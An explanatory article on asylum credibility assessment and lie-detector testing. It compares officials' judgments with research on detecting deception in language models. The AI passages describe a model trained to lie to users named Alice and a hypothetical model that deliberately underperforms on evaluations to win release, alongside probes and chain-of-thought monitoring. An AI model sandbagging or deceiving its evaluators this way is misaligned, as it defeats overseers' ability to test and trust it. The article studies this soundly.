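# Asylum credibility assessment, border lie detectors and the testing of lie detectors for AI systems

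## How a lie detector is tested, and why asylum is a hard case

A lie detector is any method of telling honest statements from dishonest ones. Examples include the polygraph, an interviewer's checklist, and software that scores a voice recording or a written answer. States have long wanted such methods at their borders and in their asylum offices. An asylum officer must decide whether to believe an applicant's account, which lawyers call credibility assessment. Border guards make a faster judgment about all kinds of travellers. A European research project built iBorderCtrl, an automated interview system meant to pick out deceptive travellers, for border guards rather than asylum officers. More recently, researchers have started to build lie detectors for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they worry that an AI system might deceive the people who test and use it.

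In principle, researchers can test a lie detector by running it on statements known to be lies and statements known to be honest, then counting its mistakes. To do this, they need to know the ground truth, meaning what was actually the case, independently of the detector. Asylum officers hardly ever learn the ground truth, and researchers who study language models often cannot agree on it. When few cases have a known answer, it is hard to tell whether a detector can be trusted.

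### Lies, errors and strategic deception

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose a woman tells an asylum officer that the police arrested her in March, but she has mixed up the months and the arrest happened in May. Her statement is false, but it isn't a lie. People with no reason to lie make many such memory errors. *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* (Herlihy, Evans Cameron and Turner, 2023) describes a British study in which researchers interviewed refugees twice. The refugees had come through a resettlement programme and had no asylum claim to win, yet 32% of the details they gave changed between interviews.

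The woman is lying if she knows that the police never arrested her. But people can also lie without planning to. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, warns in its handbook on refugee status that people who feared the authorities at home may be afraid to speak freely to any authority. Such an applicant might deny out of habit that he ever joined a political party, even when the truth would help his claim.

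Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve a goal. For example, a man from a quiet city might expect people from a besieged town to get protection. He is deceiving strategically if he therefore memorises the town's streets and tells the officer he lived there. Strategic deception differs from lying because it requires a goal and can be done without saying anything false.

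The same distinctions apply to language models, though with more room for argument. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training text contained the wrong year has made an error. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a model from earlier work that was trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. If the model has the right answer and gives Alice a wrong one, it lies. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who wrote the paper and work at Google DeepMind, think the model is probably carrying out a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead, and not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for cases such as a model that underperforms on an evaluation because it reasons that a poor result makes its release more likely.

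Smith and colleagues propose telling habit from strategy by changing the circumstances and seeing what happens. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets it let out. A strategic bluffer, such as a poker player, would stop once the opponent had seen through the bluff.

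### What an asylum decision has to establish

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their own country who cannot or will not rely on its protection because of a well-founded fear of persecution. The persecution must be based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Herlihy and Turner (2015), in *Untested assumptions*, call this a most unusual legal definition because it centres on an emotion. The applicant must also have good reason for the fear, so the officer has to predict what would happen if the applicant returned, mostly from evidence about the past.

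The EU Agency for Asylum (EUAA) sets out three steps for assessing an asylum claim in its *Practical Guide Evidence Risk Assessment* (2024). Officers first gather evidence and divide the claim into "material facts", for instance that special forces raided the applicant's house in January 2022. They then decide which of these facts to accept, which is the credibility assessment proper. Finally, they estimate the risk of persecution from the accepted facts. Because officers leave out any fact they disbelieve when they assess risk, Skrifvars and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations*, treat the credibility step as the key to the whole decision.

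Other courts can usually check a disputed story against independent evidence. A criminal trial tends to have witnesses and may have fingerprints or DNA, and an injury claim comes with medical records. Herlihy and colleagues point out that an asylum officer often has only general information about the country and the applicant's testimony. People who flee leave papers behind, and trying to obtain them later can endanger relatives. Persecutors hide what they do, sometimes in regions that no journalist or international body can enter. The officer also cannot call the police in the applicant's home town, because confidentiality rules forbid contact that would reveal the application to the alleged persecutor.

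Even when documents exist, they do not always settle the matter. EUAA warns that in some countries forged papers circulate alongside genuine ones that people obtained through corruption. Torture may also leave no mark that a doctor can find.

Because of this shortage, asylum law requires less proof. UNHCR's *Note on Burden and Standard of Proof in Refugee Claims* (1998) advises that an adjudicator need not be fully convinced of every assertion, and that persecution on return need only be reasonably possible. The note draws on rulings from several countries. The United States Supreme Court held in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* that a fear can be well-founded even when the chance of the feared event is below 50%. Britain's House of Lords required a "reasonable degree of likelihood", citing the gravity of a wrong decision, and Australia's High Court required a "real chance".

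Those rulings concern the future risk. Doubts about past events fall under another principle, the benefit of the doubt, which says that remaining doubt should not count against an applicant whose account is on the whole coherent and plausible. UNHCR applies it only if the examiner has first obtained and checked all the available evidence and is satisfied that the applicant is generally credible, and if the statements do not contradict generally known facts. The EU's 2011 directive on who qualifies for protection went further and barred officers from rejecting an undocumented fact if the applicant met a fixed set of conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2024) replaced that directive from 1 July 2026.

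So the decision depends on the applicant's own account. Skrifvars and colleagues list the five indicators that UNHCR recommends for judging it: sufficient detail, internal consistency, agreement with other witnesses, agreement with outside information, and plausibility. EUAA tells officers that they may not always be able to "establish the truth". They can only decide whether it is reasonable to accept a fact.

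Since June 2026 the same judgment can also determine how fast a case moves. According to EUAA (2026), national authorities must use an accelerated procedure, with a three-month limit, when they have objective indications that a claim is clearly unconvincing or that the applicant intentionally gave false information.

### Scoring a detector

In this invented example, a detector examines 100 statements, and the testers already know that 20 are lies and 80 are honest. The detector flags the ones it classes as lies.

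| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Honest statements | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of honest statements that it doesn't flag, here 64 of 80, or 80%. The 16 honest statements that it does flag are false positives. In an asylum office, a false positive is a truthful applicant who the officer thinks is lying.

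Overall, the detector in the table is right 79 times out of 100, while a detector that never flagged anything would be right 80 times. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for honest statements outnumbering lies. The detector scores 77.5% on this measure. One that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as chance, because it clears every honest statement but catches no lies.

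Many automated detectors produce a score instead of a verdict, and someone has to choose the score above which a statement is flagged as a lie. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more lies but also flags more honest people. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement. The 20 lies and 80 honest statements form 1,600 pairs, so if the lie has the higher score in 1,360 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. An agency can't tell from a good AUROC how many honest people it will accuse, because that depends on the threshold it picks.

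The person reading a flag usually wants to know something else again, namely how likely it is that this flagged statement is a lie. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are lies. In the table it is 15 of 31, or 48%, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The answer depends on the base rate, the share of lies among all the cases a detector will meet:

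positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 40 of the 100 statements were lies instead of 20, the same detector would flag 30 lies and 12 honest statements. Its positive predictive value would rise to 71%, solely because a larger share of the statements were lies. At a border, where most travellers are presumably honest, the positive predictive value would fall. Nobody knows the base rate of lies in asylum claims, so nobody can work out how likely a flagged statement is to be a lie, even if the detector has excellent laboratory results.

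None of these measures determines how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, but asylum law treats sending a refugee back to persecution as the worse mistake. Its low standard of proof and the benefit of the doubt allow some undeserved grants of protection in order to avoid this. A detector suited to asylum law would need very high specificity, and its users would have to accept that it would miss many lies.

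### Signs, facts and beliefs

Tools called lie detectors measure quite different things. Some register a bodily or behavioural sign that their makers think accompanies lying, such as a tremor in the voice, a movement of the face or a hesitation. An officer who distrusts an applicant because of their manner relies on the same idea. This approach works only if liars show the sign and honest people mostly do not. That condition is harder to meet in asylum interviews because, as Herlihy and Turner report, the symptoms of post-traumatic stress overlap with the behaviour that people expect of liars.

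Other tools check a claim against outside facts. An officer can compare a passport with specimens in a database, or an account of a demonstration with news reports from that day. This can show that a statement is false, but it cannot separate a lie from an error because it does not show that the speaker knew the statement was false.

EUAA gives an invented example of a true claim that looks false. A young woman's description of her home country is vague and contains mistakes, and she cannot explain why when the officer asks. She then produces a reliable passport from that country. Women of her social class there live mostly inside the home and see little of the outside world. This was so obvious to her that she never thought to mention it.

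Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and no instrument can read an applicant's beliefs. With language models, researchers can at least look inside the system. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal numerical states, in the hope that they differ when the model outputs a statement it holds to be false. Researchers may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, for signs of an intention to mislead. Whether either method captures a belief is disputed, as is what, if anything, a model believes.

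Asylum poses a further complication because an applicant's honesty does not determine whether they legally qualify as a refugee. UNHCR instructs examiners that untrue statements are not in themselves a reason to refuse refugee status. A woman who lies about her route to Europe may still face prison at home, and a man may honestly describe a fear of something that does not amount to persecution. Even a flawless lie detector would therefore leave most of the decision to the officer.

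### Where the labels come from

Every example in a test set has a label, "lie" or "honest", which may differ from the ground truth. Suppose officials label the 100 statements, marking 4 of the 20 lies as honest and 8 of the 80 honest statements as lies. A perfect detector tested against these labels would appear to catch only 16 of 24 "lies", a sensitivity of 67%, while a detector that reproduced the officials' judgments, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

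Past asylum decisions make poor labels for this reason, and also because a refusal may not mean the officer disbelieved the applicant. An officer can accept every word of an account and still find the risk too small. Officials also have little chance to learn from their mistakes because, as Skrifvars and colleagues note, people who make decisions in fields where the ground truth is impossible to know seldom get the feedback they would need.

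Researchers usually deal with this problem by creating lies to test on. Psychologists instruct volunteers to lie in a laboratory. The nearest equivalent for a language model is prompted lying, in which a model makes false statements because its instructions require or encourage them. Researchers can also build a model organism, a model trained to have a known hidden behaviour, and see whether a detector picks up that behaviour. These methods give the experimenter more control over the labels, but the resulting falsehoods may not resemble the deception that the detector is meant to catch. A model told to play a dishonest character, for example, may only be following a script. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack the clearly labelled examples of strategic deception they need, and they regard designing tests that provide them as the field's main bottleneck.

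## What records of asylum decisions show about credibility judgments

Nobody can check most asylum decisions against the facts, so researchers have studied the authorities' records. Some read the written reasons for refusals to find out why officials disbelieved applicants. Others compare how often different officials grant asylum in similar cases.

### Finnish decision letters

For *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations*, Skrifvars and colleagues obtained 200 randomly selected case files that the Finnish Immigration Service had processed in 2017 and 2018. They excluded 46 files without a concluding decision and 98 whose letters did not explicitly discuss the applicant's credibility. In the remaining 56, they marked every "assumption", meaning a remark about the applicant's account together with the conclusion the official drew from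 it. For example, they counted a statement that a kidnapping story lacked detail and therefore did not reflect a true event, but not a remark that only called the applicant inconsistent. Identifying assumptions took some judgment. When two of the researchers coded the same letters separately, both marked 88 of the 109 assumptions that at least one of them found.

The 56 letters contained 449 assumptions, and 72% of these counted against the applicant. Almost a third concerned consistency. Officials expected a true account to stay the same between interviews, match what relatives said and agree with reports about the country. Almost a quarter concerned detail, such as dates, durations, names and the exact words of a conversation. In roughly another quarter, officials assumed that a threat was not aimed at the applicant personally, though the researchers often could not tell whether the official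 disbelieved the applicant or was applying the legal test of risk.

Other assumptions were about how people behave. One official did not believe a woman had heard her rapist's name, because she had also said she was partly unconscious at the time. Another found it implausible that a renowned lawyer would have only one inexperienced employee. Officials' estimates of how long a threat lasts ranged from a few months to several years.

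These expectations only partly match psychological research. People usually remember the core of an event, even a traumatic one, so an official can reasonably expect an applicant to recall being arrested. But Skrifvars and colleagues found no scientific reason to expect a truthful person to remember all the surrounding details or to tell the story the same way each time. In a few letters the official excused a gap because of the applicant's age or mental health, but in most the official mentioned no innocent explanation.

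Of the 56 cases, 47 were refusals. Finland refuses a smaller share of its applicants than that, but its officials don't have to explain their reasoning when they grant a claim, so most grants dropped out of the sample. The officials may have heard equally vague and inconsistent accounts from people they believed, in which case vagueness did not decide the refusals. The letters also don't show how many liars the officials believed, or which applicants were in fact lying. An official can refuse a dishonest applicant for a bad reason and still be right about the dishonesty.

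### Reasons for disbelief in Canada

Canadian adjudicators must state in writing why they disbelieved a claimant. *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections* (Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie, 2025) analysed 120 refusals from 2019. They were written by 78 adjudicators at the Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides Canadian claims. In 89 of the refusals, the adjudicator found that the claimant had lied about some aspect of the danger they said they faced.

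Law students first recorded the reasons each adjudicator relied on. Adjudicators cited inconsistency in 88% of the 89 decisions. In 67%, they gave no weight to the claimant's supporting evidence, usually because the claimant had already lost credibility for other reasons. In 38%, they thought the claimant had not acted like someone in danger, for instance by leaving late or going back home. Three refugee lawyers then judged how much each reason would matter if the claimant challenged the refusal in court. They thought inconsistency alone could arguably have been enough for a court to uphold the credibility finding in 32 of the 78 decisions that cited it.

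Graduate students in psychology looked for the beliefs about people behind these reasons. In 67% of the decisions they found the belief that people can explain their own memory, motives and behaviour. This is partly because fair procedure requires an adjudicator who notices a discrepancy to give the claimant a chance to respond. The adjudicator might ask why she said three weeks at her first interview and four weeks now. The claimant may not know. Evans Cameron and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people often don't know what caused their own decisions, and make up a plausible explanation when asked for one. A truthful claimant can therefore give a poor or unintentionally false answer, which the adjudicator may count as further evidence against her.

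Earlier studies of British and Australian decisions found similar assumptions, especially about consistency. Assumptions about demeanour appeared in 37% of the Canadian decisions but in none of the Finnish letters. Finnish officials may pay less attention to how applicants behave, or they may not write it down. Evans Cameron and colleagues warn that written reasons may not be the real ones. An adjudicator who distrusts a claimant on instinct could cite an inconsistency because a court will accept that reason.

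### Claims about faith and sexual orientation

Some applicants have to prove something about their inner life, such as a religious belief. A man who says he has converted to Christianity may have a baptism certificate, but the official wants to know whether he believes. *A review of psycho-legal issues in credibility assessments of asylum claims* (Selim, Korkman and colleagues, 2022) covered 21 studies of claims based on religion and found that officials commonly quiz applicants on doctrine and scripture.

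The main objection to these quizzes is that religious knowledge isn't a reliable sign of sincerity. How much believers know depends on their age, gender and schooling, so a devout person with little education may fail. It may also be possible for an impostor to pass after a few weeks of preparation. Officials also expect converts to give a reasoned account of their change of faith, although some conversions are sudden or follow an emotional crisis, and recent converts may still have doubts.

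Claims based on sexual orientation raise the same difficulty. Officials in several countries have expected gay applicants to know the local gay scene or to have joined a pride march. In Finland, Skrifvars and colleagues found that some officials expected detailed accounts of how an applicant's sexual identity developed and took an inability to describe private feelings as a sign of lying.

No one knows how often such reasoning leads to a wrong refusal. Most of the studies that Selim and colleagues reviewed used published case law, and only one analysed interview transcripts. Tribunals generally publish a decision only if it contains something new.

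### How far adjudicators differ

Grant rates cover far more cases than researchers can by reading letters, and they include successful claims. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that an applicant's chance of winning asylum in the United States depended strongly on the immigration judge's gender and previous career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer. They wrote that in many cases the most important moment is when a clerk randomly assigns the case to an official.

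The gaps remain very wide. The American figures in this table cover six years of decisions up to August 2025 and come from *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses US government records. The Canadian figures are for members of the Immigration and Refugee Board who decided at least 30 cases in 2024 and come from Rehaag's *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates* (2025).

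| Adjudicators | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco immigration judges | 4.8% | 97.1% |
| New York immigration judges | 2.6% | 92.4% |
| Canadian board members | 3.3% | 100% |

The ordinary gap between judges is smaller than these extremes but still large. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, an older report, put the median difference at 56 percentage points. A typical applicant might have a 15% chance of being granted asylum with one judge and a 71% chance with another.

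Part of the variation is legitimate, because some judges get stronger cases. To adjust for this, Rehaag calculated what each Canadian member's grant rate would have been if they had followed the national average for each claimant's country of origin. The member who granted 3.3% of claims would have granted 70.3%, and several who granted every claim would have granted about 71%. Country of origin is a rough control, because some members specialise in particular kinds of case and some decide many strong claims on paper without a hearing.

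GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used a fuller statistical model to estimate how the same representative applicant would fare in different immigration courts between 2007 and 2014. The estimated grant rate varied between courts by 29 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative and by 38 points for people who had claimed asylum as a defence against deportation. Differences between judges also remained after GAO controlled for factors such as the judge's experience.

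### What disagreement proves

If a clerk randomly divides 200 asylum cases between two judges, about the same number of people in each group of 100 will deserve asylum. Suppose one judge grants 90 claims and the other grants 10. If 50 people in each group deserve asylum, the generous judge has wrongly granted at least 40 claims and the strict judge has wrongly refused at least 40. If 90 in each group deserve it, the generous judge may have made no mistakes, but the strict one has wrongly refused at least 80 people. If only 10 deserve it, the generous judge may have made all the mistakes. Whatever the true number, the two judges together have made at least 80 wrong decisions.

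The grant rates don't identify the 80 or show whether the judges disagreed about honesty or about risk. Similar rates would not be reassuring either, because two judges who each grant half their cases might disagree about every applicant.

This is why people can read the same figures in opposite ways. In *Era of Amnesty Is Over* (2026), the White House described the earlier US grant rate of over 50% as rubber-stamping and celebrated its fall to 7%. Probe International's *Canada has a hidden asylum policy problem* (2026) summarises a similar complaint by James Yousif, a lawyer and former board member, that Canada's board accepts 80% of claims and grants some of them without the hearings that could expose fraud. Rehaag worries instead about refugees whom Canada wrongly sends back to persecution. Settling the matter would require knowing what share of applicants deserve protection, which can't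 be determined from grant rates.

### Why officials rarely learn whether they were right

An official who wrongly disbelieves an applicant will probably never find out. Immigration services seldom track what happens to people after deportation, and someone imprisoned on return would struggle to contact the officer who refused them. Even if the person comes to no harm, the refusal may have been wrong, because someone who faces a 30% risk of persecution may well qualify as a refugee even though they will probably not be persecuted. Mistaken grants also stay hidden, because applicants who got asylum by lying have good reason not to admit it.

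Skrifvars and colleagues warn that people who judge without feedback can become more biased over time. A weather forecaster who is overconfident about rain finds out within days, but an asylum officer can believe for a whole career that liars give vague answers, and each vague applicant they refuse will seem to confirm it.

Internal quality checks do not show whether credibility judgments are correct. The Immigration and Refugee Board's *Quality Performance in the Refugee Protection Division 2025* (2025) describes a review that scores hearings and written decisions from 1 to 3 on points such as whether the reasons are transparent and intelligible. The review can improve the quality of decisions, but a clear, well-organised refusal of a truthful claimant could get full marks.

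On appeal, a second decision-maker considers whether the first one was wrong, but appeal members also differ widely in how often they allow appeals. In Canada, claimants won 30.6% of the appeals that the board's own appeal division decided on the merits in 2024. In Rehaag's figures for appeal members with at least 30 cases, one member allowed 69.1% of claimants' appeals and another 4.8%. If reversals were treated as the ground truth, a first-level official's error rate would depend on who happened to hear the appeals.

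A reversal can also rest on new evidence, so the first official may have judged sensibly on the evidence available at the time. Rehaag's appeal figures cover only refused claimants, so they leave out liars who won at the first stage. The reviewers may also share the first official's mistakes. The British and Australian studies examined appeal decisions, and the Finnish first-level officials held much the same assumptions as the people who made those decisions.

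Courts further up the appeals process tend to consider a narrower question. Canada's Federal Court considers whether a decision was legally reasonable, not whether the claimant told the truth. It overturned less than 1% of asylum decisions in the first three quarters of the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board's *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026). That share isn't directly comparable with the 30.6%, which counts only contested refusals, and it doesn't show that less than 1% of decisions were wrong.

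### Whether the usual indicators carry information

Some people who invent a story surely contradict themselves, describe something that could not have happened, or get facts about their country wrong. Defenders of credibility assessment can point to these signs to argue that officials are not guessing. But how strongly a sign indicates lying depends on how much more often liars show it than honest people do.

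Suppose that one applicant in five is lying. If 90% of liars and 80% of honest applicants contradict themselves, a contradiction raises the probability of a lie only from 20% to 22%. If 30% of liars but 5% of honest applicants make a certain kind of contradiction, finding one raises the probability to 60%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones cannot be worked out from asylum files. But the resettled refugees' accounts changed between interviews, which suggests that small discrepancies are like the first example. A contradiction about whether an arrest took place may be closer to the second.

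Plausibility is a weaker guide to credibility because it depends on what the official thinks people would do. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Governing Framework* introduces a series of papers documenting reactions that officials find unbelievable but psychologists have found to be common. It asks why anyone should disbelieve a claimant for reacting in a common way. This is a good argument against treating such a reaction as proof of lying, because doing so would produce many false positives. But the reaction could still be evidence of lying. A reaction found in 40% of honest people would be some evidence if 90% of liars reported it, but none if 40% did. Research on honest people alone can't show which is the case.

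Country information is the strongest basis for judging credibility, because it comes from outside the applicant's account. Officials also receive it through an organised research system, and Herlihy and colleagues point out that no such system exists for psychological evidence. If reliable reports show that a prison closed in 2015, they cast doubt on an applicant's claim to have been held there in 2019. The reports are less useful for confirming a story. They can show that police in a certain city beat protesters, but they rarely mention the individual applicant, and an impostor can read them too. They do not help officials decide whether a convert is sincere.

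So the indicators probably carry some information, and the gaps between judges' grant rates don't refute this. Two judges could rank applicants by believability in the same order and differ only in how believable an applicant must be to get asylum. One might grant 5% of claims and the other 95%, even though both could tell strong accounts from weak ones equally well. Researchers could test this by giving many adjudicators the same files, from claims already known to be true or false, and comparing their rankings with the truth. Ordinary records don't allow this test, because usually one adjudicator decides each case at the first level and nobody knows whether the claim was true.

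### Past decisions as labels

Asylum authorities hold many thousands of old decisions, which developers might use to train or test an automated lie detector. Labelling refused applicants as liars and successful ones as honest would produce unreliable data. In the Canadian study, the adjudicator made no finding of deception in 31 of the 120 refusals. Evans Cameron and colleagues counted the other 89 as findings of deception even if the claimant had told a single deliberate lie and the adjudicator otherwise believed them. Labelling such a claimant a liar would mark all of their true statements as lies.

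The labels would also change with the government. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that American immigration judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases in June 2026, down from over 50% earlier in the decade. Some of the fall comes from new judges, since 279 judges, out of 735 at the start, resigned or lost their jobs in the 2025 and 2026 financial years. TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021–2026. Three-quarters of them refused a larger share of claims at the end than at the beginning, by 33 percentage points on average. Changes in policy and in the mix of cases may explain part of this, and a sudden rise in lying is unlikely to explain all of it.

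Schuettler (2025), in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*, reported that the New York judges whom the administration dismissed on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average. A detector trained on their decisions would learn to classify most applicants as truthful. It would appear to miss many lies if it were then tested against the decisions of much stricter judges, even if both groups of applicants were equally honest.

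## What experiments show about people judging truthfulness

Asylum files don't show how often credibility judgments are right, but psychologists can measure this in experiments because they decide who lies. Typically, a researcher asks some volunteers to tell the truth on camera and others to lie. A second group, who have never met the speakers, then judge whether each statement is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies of this kind, with 4,435 speakers and 24,483 judges. It excluded studies in which the judges had training or a device such as a polygraph. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

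The judges recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the honest statements, so they mistook 39% of the honest statements for lies. If one asylum applicant in five were lying, a verdict of "liar" from such a judge would raise the probability that the applicant was lying from 20% to only 23%. The judges also leaned towards belief, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. They called about 56% of the statements true, although usually only half were.

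Once Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance differences between samples, accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points, so the low average was not due to a few bad studies. People have some ability to tell lies from truths, and the effect is a respectable size by the standards of social psychology, but it is far too small to rely on when judging one person.

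In experiments, people were worst at judging truthfulness when they watched silent video of the speaker. People who both saw and heard the speaker did not do significantly better than people who only heard the statement or only read it. American courts nonetheless tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

Speakers looked more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be believed. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine a liar as anxious and tormented, and that an honest person with a lot at stake can look like that too. Asylum seekers who expect prison or torture if an official disbelieves them have more at stake than almost anyone.

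### Why lies are hard to see

Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact. Police, customs and immigration officers believe this too, and like other people they expect liars to fidget and hesitate.

In *Cues to deception*, DePaulo and colleagues (2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible signs relate to lying. Many had no detectable link to lying, or only a weak one. Liars seemed somewhat tenser and less forthcoming, and their stories were less compelling and contained fewer ordinary imperfections than honest ones. An official who holds every small flaw against an applicant may therefore be mistaking a sign of honesty for a sign of lying.

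Even these modest differences may be overstated. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how small studies and selective publication can inflate them. A small study can find a large difference by chance. If journals publish those results and reject studies that found nothing, the average published difference will be too high.

People might detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs, or because the right signs are too faint to help much. In *Why do lie-catchers fail*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared the behaviour that makes people suspicious with the behaviour of actual liars. The two matched fairly well, and Hartwig and Bond concluded that the main problem is the weakness of the signs. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve officials' judgments by correcting their misconceptions. An official who stopped worrying about eye contact would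 make one mistake less often but would have few better signs to rely on.

Professional experience does not seem to help much either. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises research showing that people such as police officers are not significantly better at spotting lies than anyone else. But it also reports accuracy of around 70% for people who use structured methods. These include checklists for scoring the content of a statement and interview techniques such as withholding evidence until the interviewee has given an account that it may contradict. Judging a statement only by how detailed it is can also work.

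So the 54% figure describes untrained people relying on their impressions, not a limit on what anyone can achieve. Even so, if one applicant in five were lying and a method correctly judged 70% of both lies and truths, only 37% of the people it flagged would be liars. The methods may also transfer poorly to asylum cases, because an officer may have no evidence to hold back, and trauma and culture both affect how much detail an honest person gives.

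Asylum officers may question an applicant for hours and check the answers against country reports, which could make them more accurate than the judges in most of these experiments, who saw one short statement from a stranger. But officers usually work through an interpreter and with someone from another culture, which could make them less accurate. The experiments give good reason to distrust an officer's impression of an applicant's manner, although they do not measure how accurate asylum officers are.

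### An applicant's manner

Rogers, Fox and Herlihy (2014) tested how an applicant's manner affects belief when the story stays the same in *The importance of looking credible*. They turned an asylum seeker's published story into an interview script, which an actor performed in four ways. In one version he showed signs of post-traumatic stress, such as jumpiness and pauses in which he seemed to relive events. In another he showed behaviour the researchers had taken from studies of deception. A third version combined both sets of behaviour, and the fourth had neither.

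Each of 118 students at a London university watched one version and rated how credible the man and his story were, from 1 (most credible) to 10 (least credible).

| Behaviour in the interview | Viewers | Average rating (lower is more credible) |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma only | 31 | 4.51 |
| Deception only | 28 | 5.52 |
| Neither | 30 | 5.56 |
| Both | 29 | 6.38 |

Rogers and colleagues had expected signs of trauma to make the man less credible, because they resemble how people expect a liar to behave. Instead, viewers believed him most when he showed only signs of trauma and least when he showed both kinds of behaviour. Only the difference between those two versions remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

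Herlihy and Turner later cited this experiment as evidence that post-traumatic stress can lead to wrong judgments about credibility. Their reading is fair for people whose behaviour is confusing, but someone who matches the public image of a trauma victim may be believed more readily.

The viewers' comments suggest that they wanted the man's emotions to fit his story. Many who saw the version with neither set of behaviours thought he was not upset enough. That expectation would count against some genuine victims, since people with post-traumatic stress can appear controlled or numb. Viewers tended to attribute his pauses to distress in the trauma version but to invention in the version with both sets of behaviours. One viewer of the trauma version thought the man must be lying because he stopped shaking when he stopped describing the worst events.

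Many viewers seem to have decided whether they believed the man and then found behaviour to justify the decision. Officials may do the same when they write their reasons. Viewers' politics probably also played a part, as those who felt more warmly towards asylum seekers in general tended to find him more credible.

The viewers were students, not officials, and they saw only one actor tell one story. Because the story was the same each time, the experiment cannot show which viewers judged correctly, but it does show that a change in the actor's manner can make the same words more or less believable.

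### Refugees with little reason to lie

*Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002) tested a different assumption, that honest people tell the same story twice. The researchers recruited 27 Kosovan Albanians and 16 Bosnians who had resettled in Britain, and found that their accounts changed between interviews. None of the refugees had needed to describe persecution to get permission to stay, and the research was separate from any medical treatment or legal case.

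Herlihy interviewed each person twice through an interpreter, three to 32 weeks apart. In the first interview, each participant chose one traumatic and one non-traumatic event from their life. She asked 15 set questions about each event, such as when it happened, and after each answer asked whether that detail was central or peripheral to the experience. In the second interview, she asked the same questions about the same events. The participants also completed questionnaires on post-traumatic stress and depression. Four Bosnians dropped out after the first interview, which left 39 people.

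The researchers calculated a discrepancy rate by dividing the number of changed or new details in the second interview by the number of details in the first. For example, someone who gave 20 details, later changed four of them and added two more would have a rate of 6 ÷ 20, or 0.30. Every participant's account contained discrepancies, with rates ranging from 0.01 to 0.65 and averaging 0.32. The average includes new details as well as changed ones, so it does not mean that people contradicted themselves on a third of the details. But asylum officials may also hold late additions against an applicant. British guidelines at the time said that both discrepancies and new claims of mistreatment could affect credibility.

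Details that the participants considered peripheral changed more often than central ones. This fits other research on memory, though the result was less certain among the Kosovans alone. The finding matters for asylum because officials often ask about peripheral details, on the theory that an impostor can invent the outline of an event but not its details.

Herlihy and colleagues found that among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, those who waited longer between interviews had more discrepancies in their accounts (a correlation of 0.70). They found no such link among people with milder symptoms. Months or years can pass between a first asylum interview and an appeal, so if this is right, longer delays make the most traumatised applicants look less honest.

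That finding needs more support than the others. The researchers had not predicted it and acknowledged that it could be a fluke. The Bosnians had waited 159 days on average and the Kosovans only 29, but the Bosnians were also about ten years older. With so few people, it is hard to separate the effect of waiting from other differences between the groups.

Herlihy and colleagues could not show why the accounts changed, but they suggested several innocent reasons. People who had lived through many similar events sometimes seemed to mix them up. Mood may matter too. One man, for example, first said that military police had "slapped around" him and others, and later that they had been "badly beaten". Some people may also have kept searching their memories after the first interview, or talked to others who had been present at the events.

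People other than refugees also change their accounts of traumatic events. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies describes a study in which 59 American veterans of the Gulf War completed a checklist of 19 war experiences one month after their return and again two years later. Fifty-two changed at least one answer. The item that changed most often was whether they had faced an extreme threat to their personal safety, which an asylum official might think nobody could forget. About 36% changed their answer, with as many going from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". Evans Cameron, in *Refugee Status Determination and the Limits of Memory*, argues that such changes are typically more pronounced when vulnerable people recall upsetting events under stress.

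### What honest people alone can show

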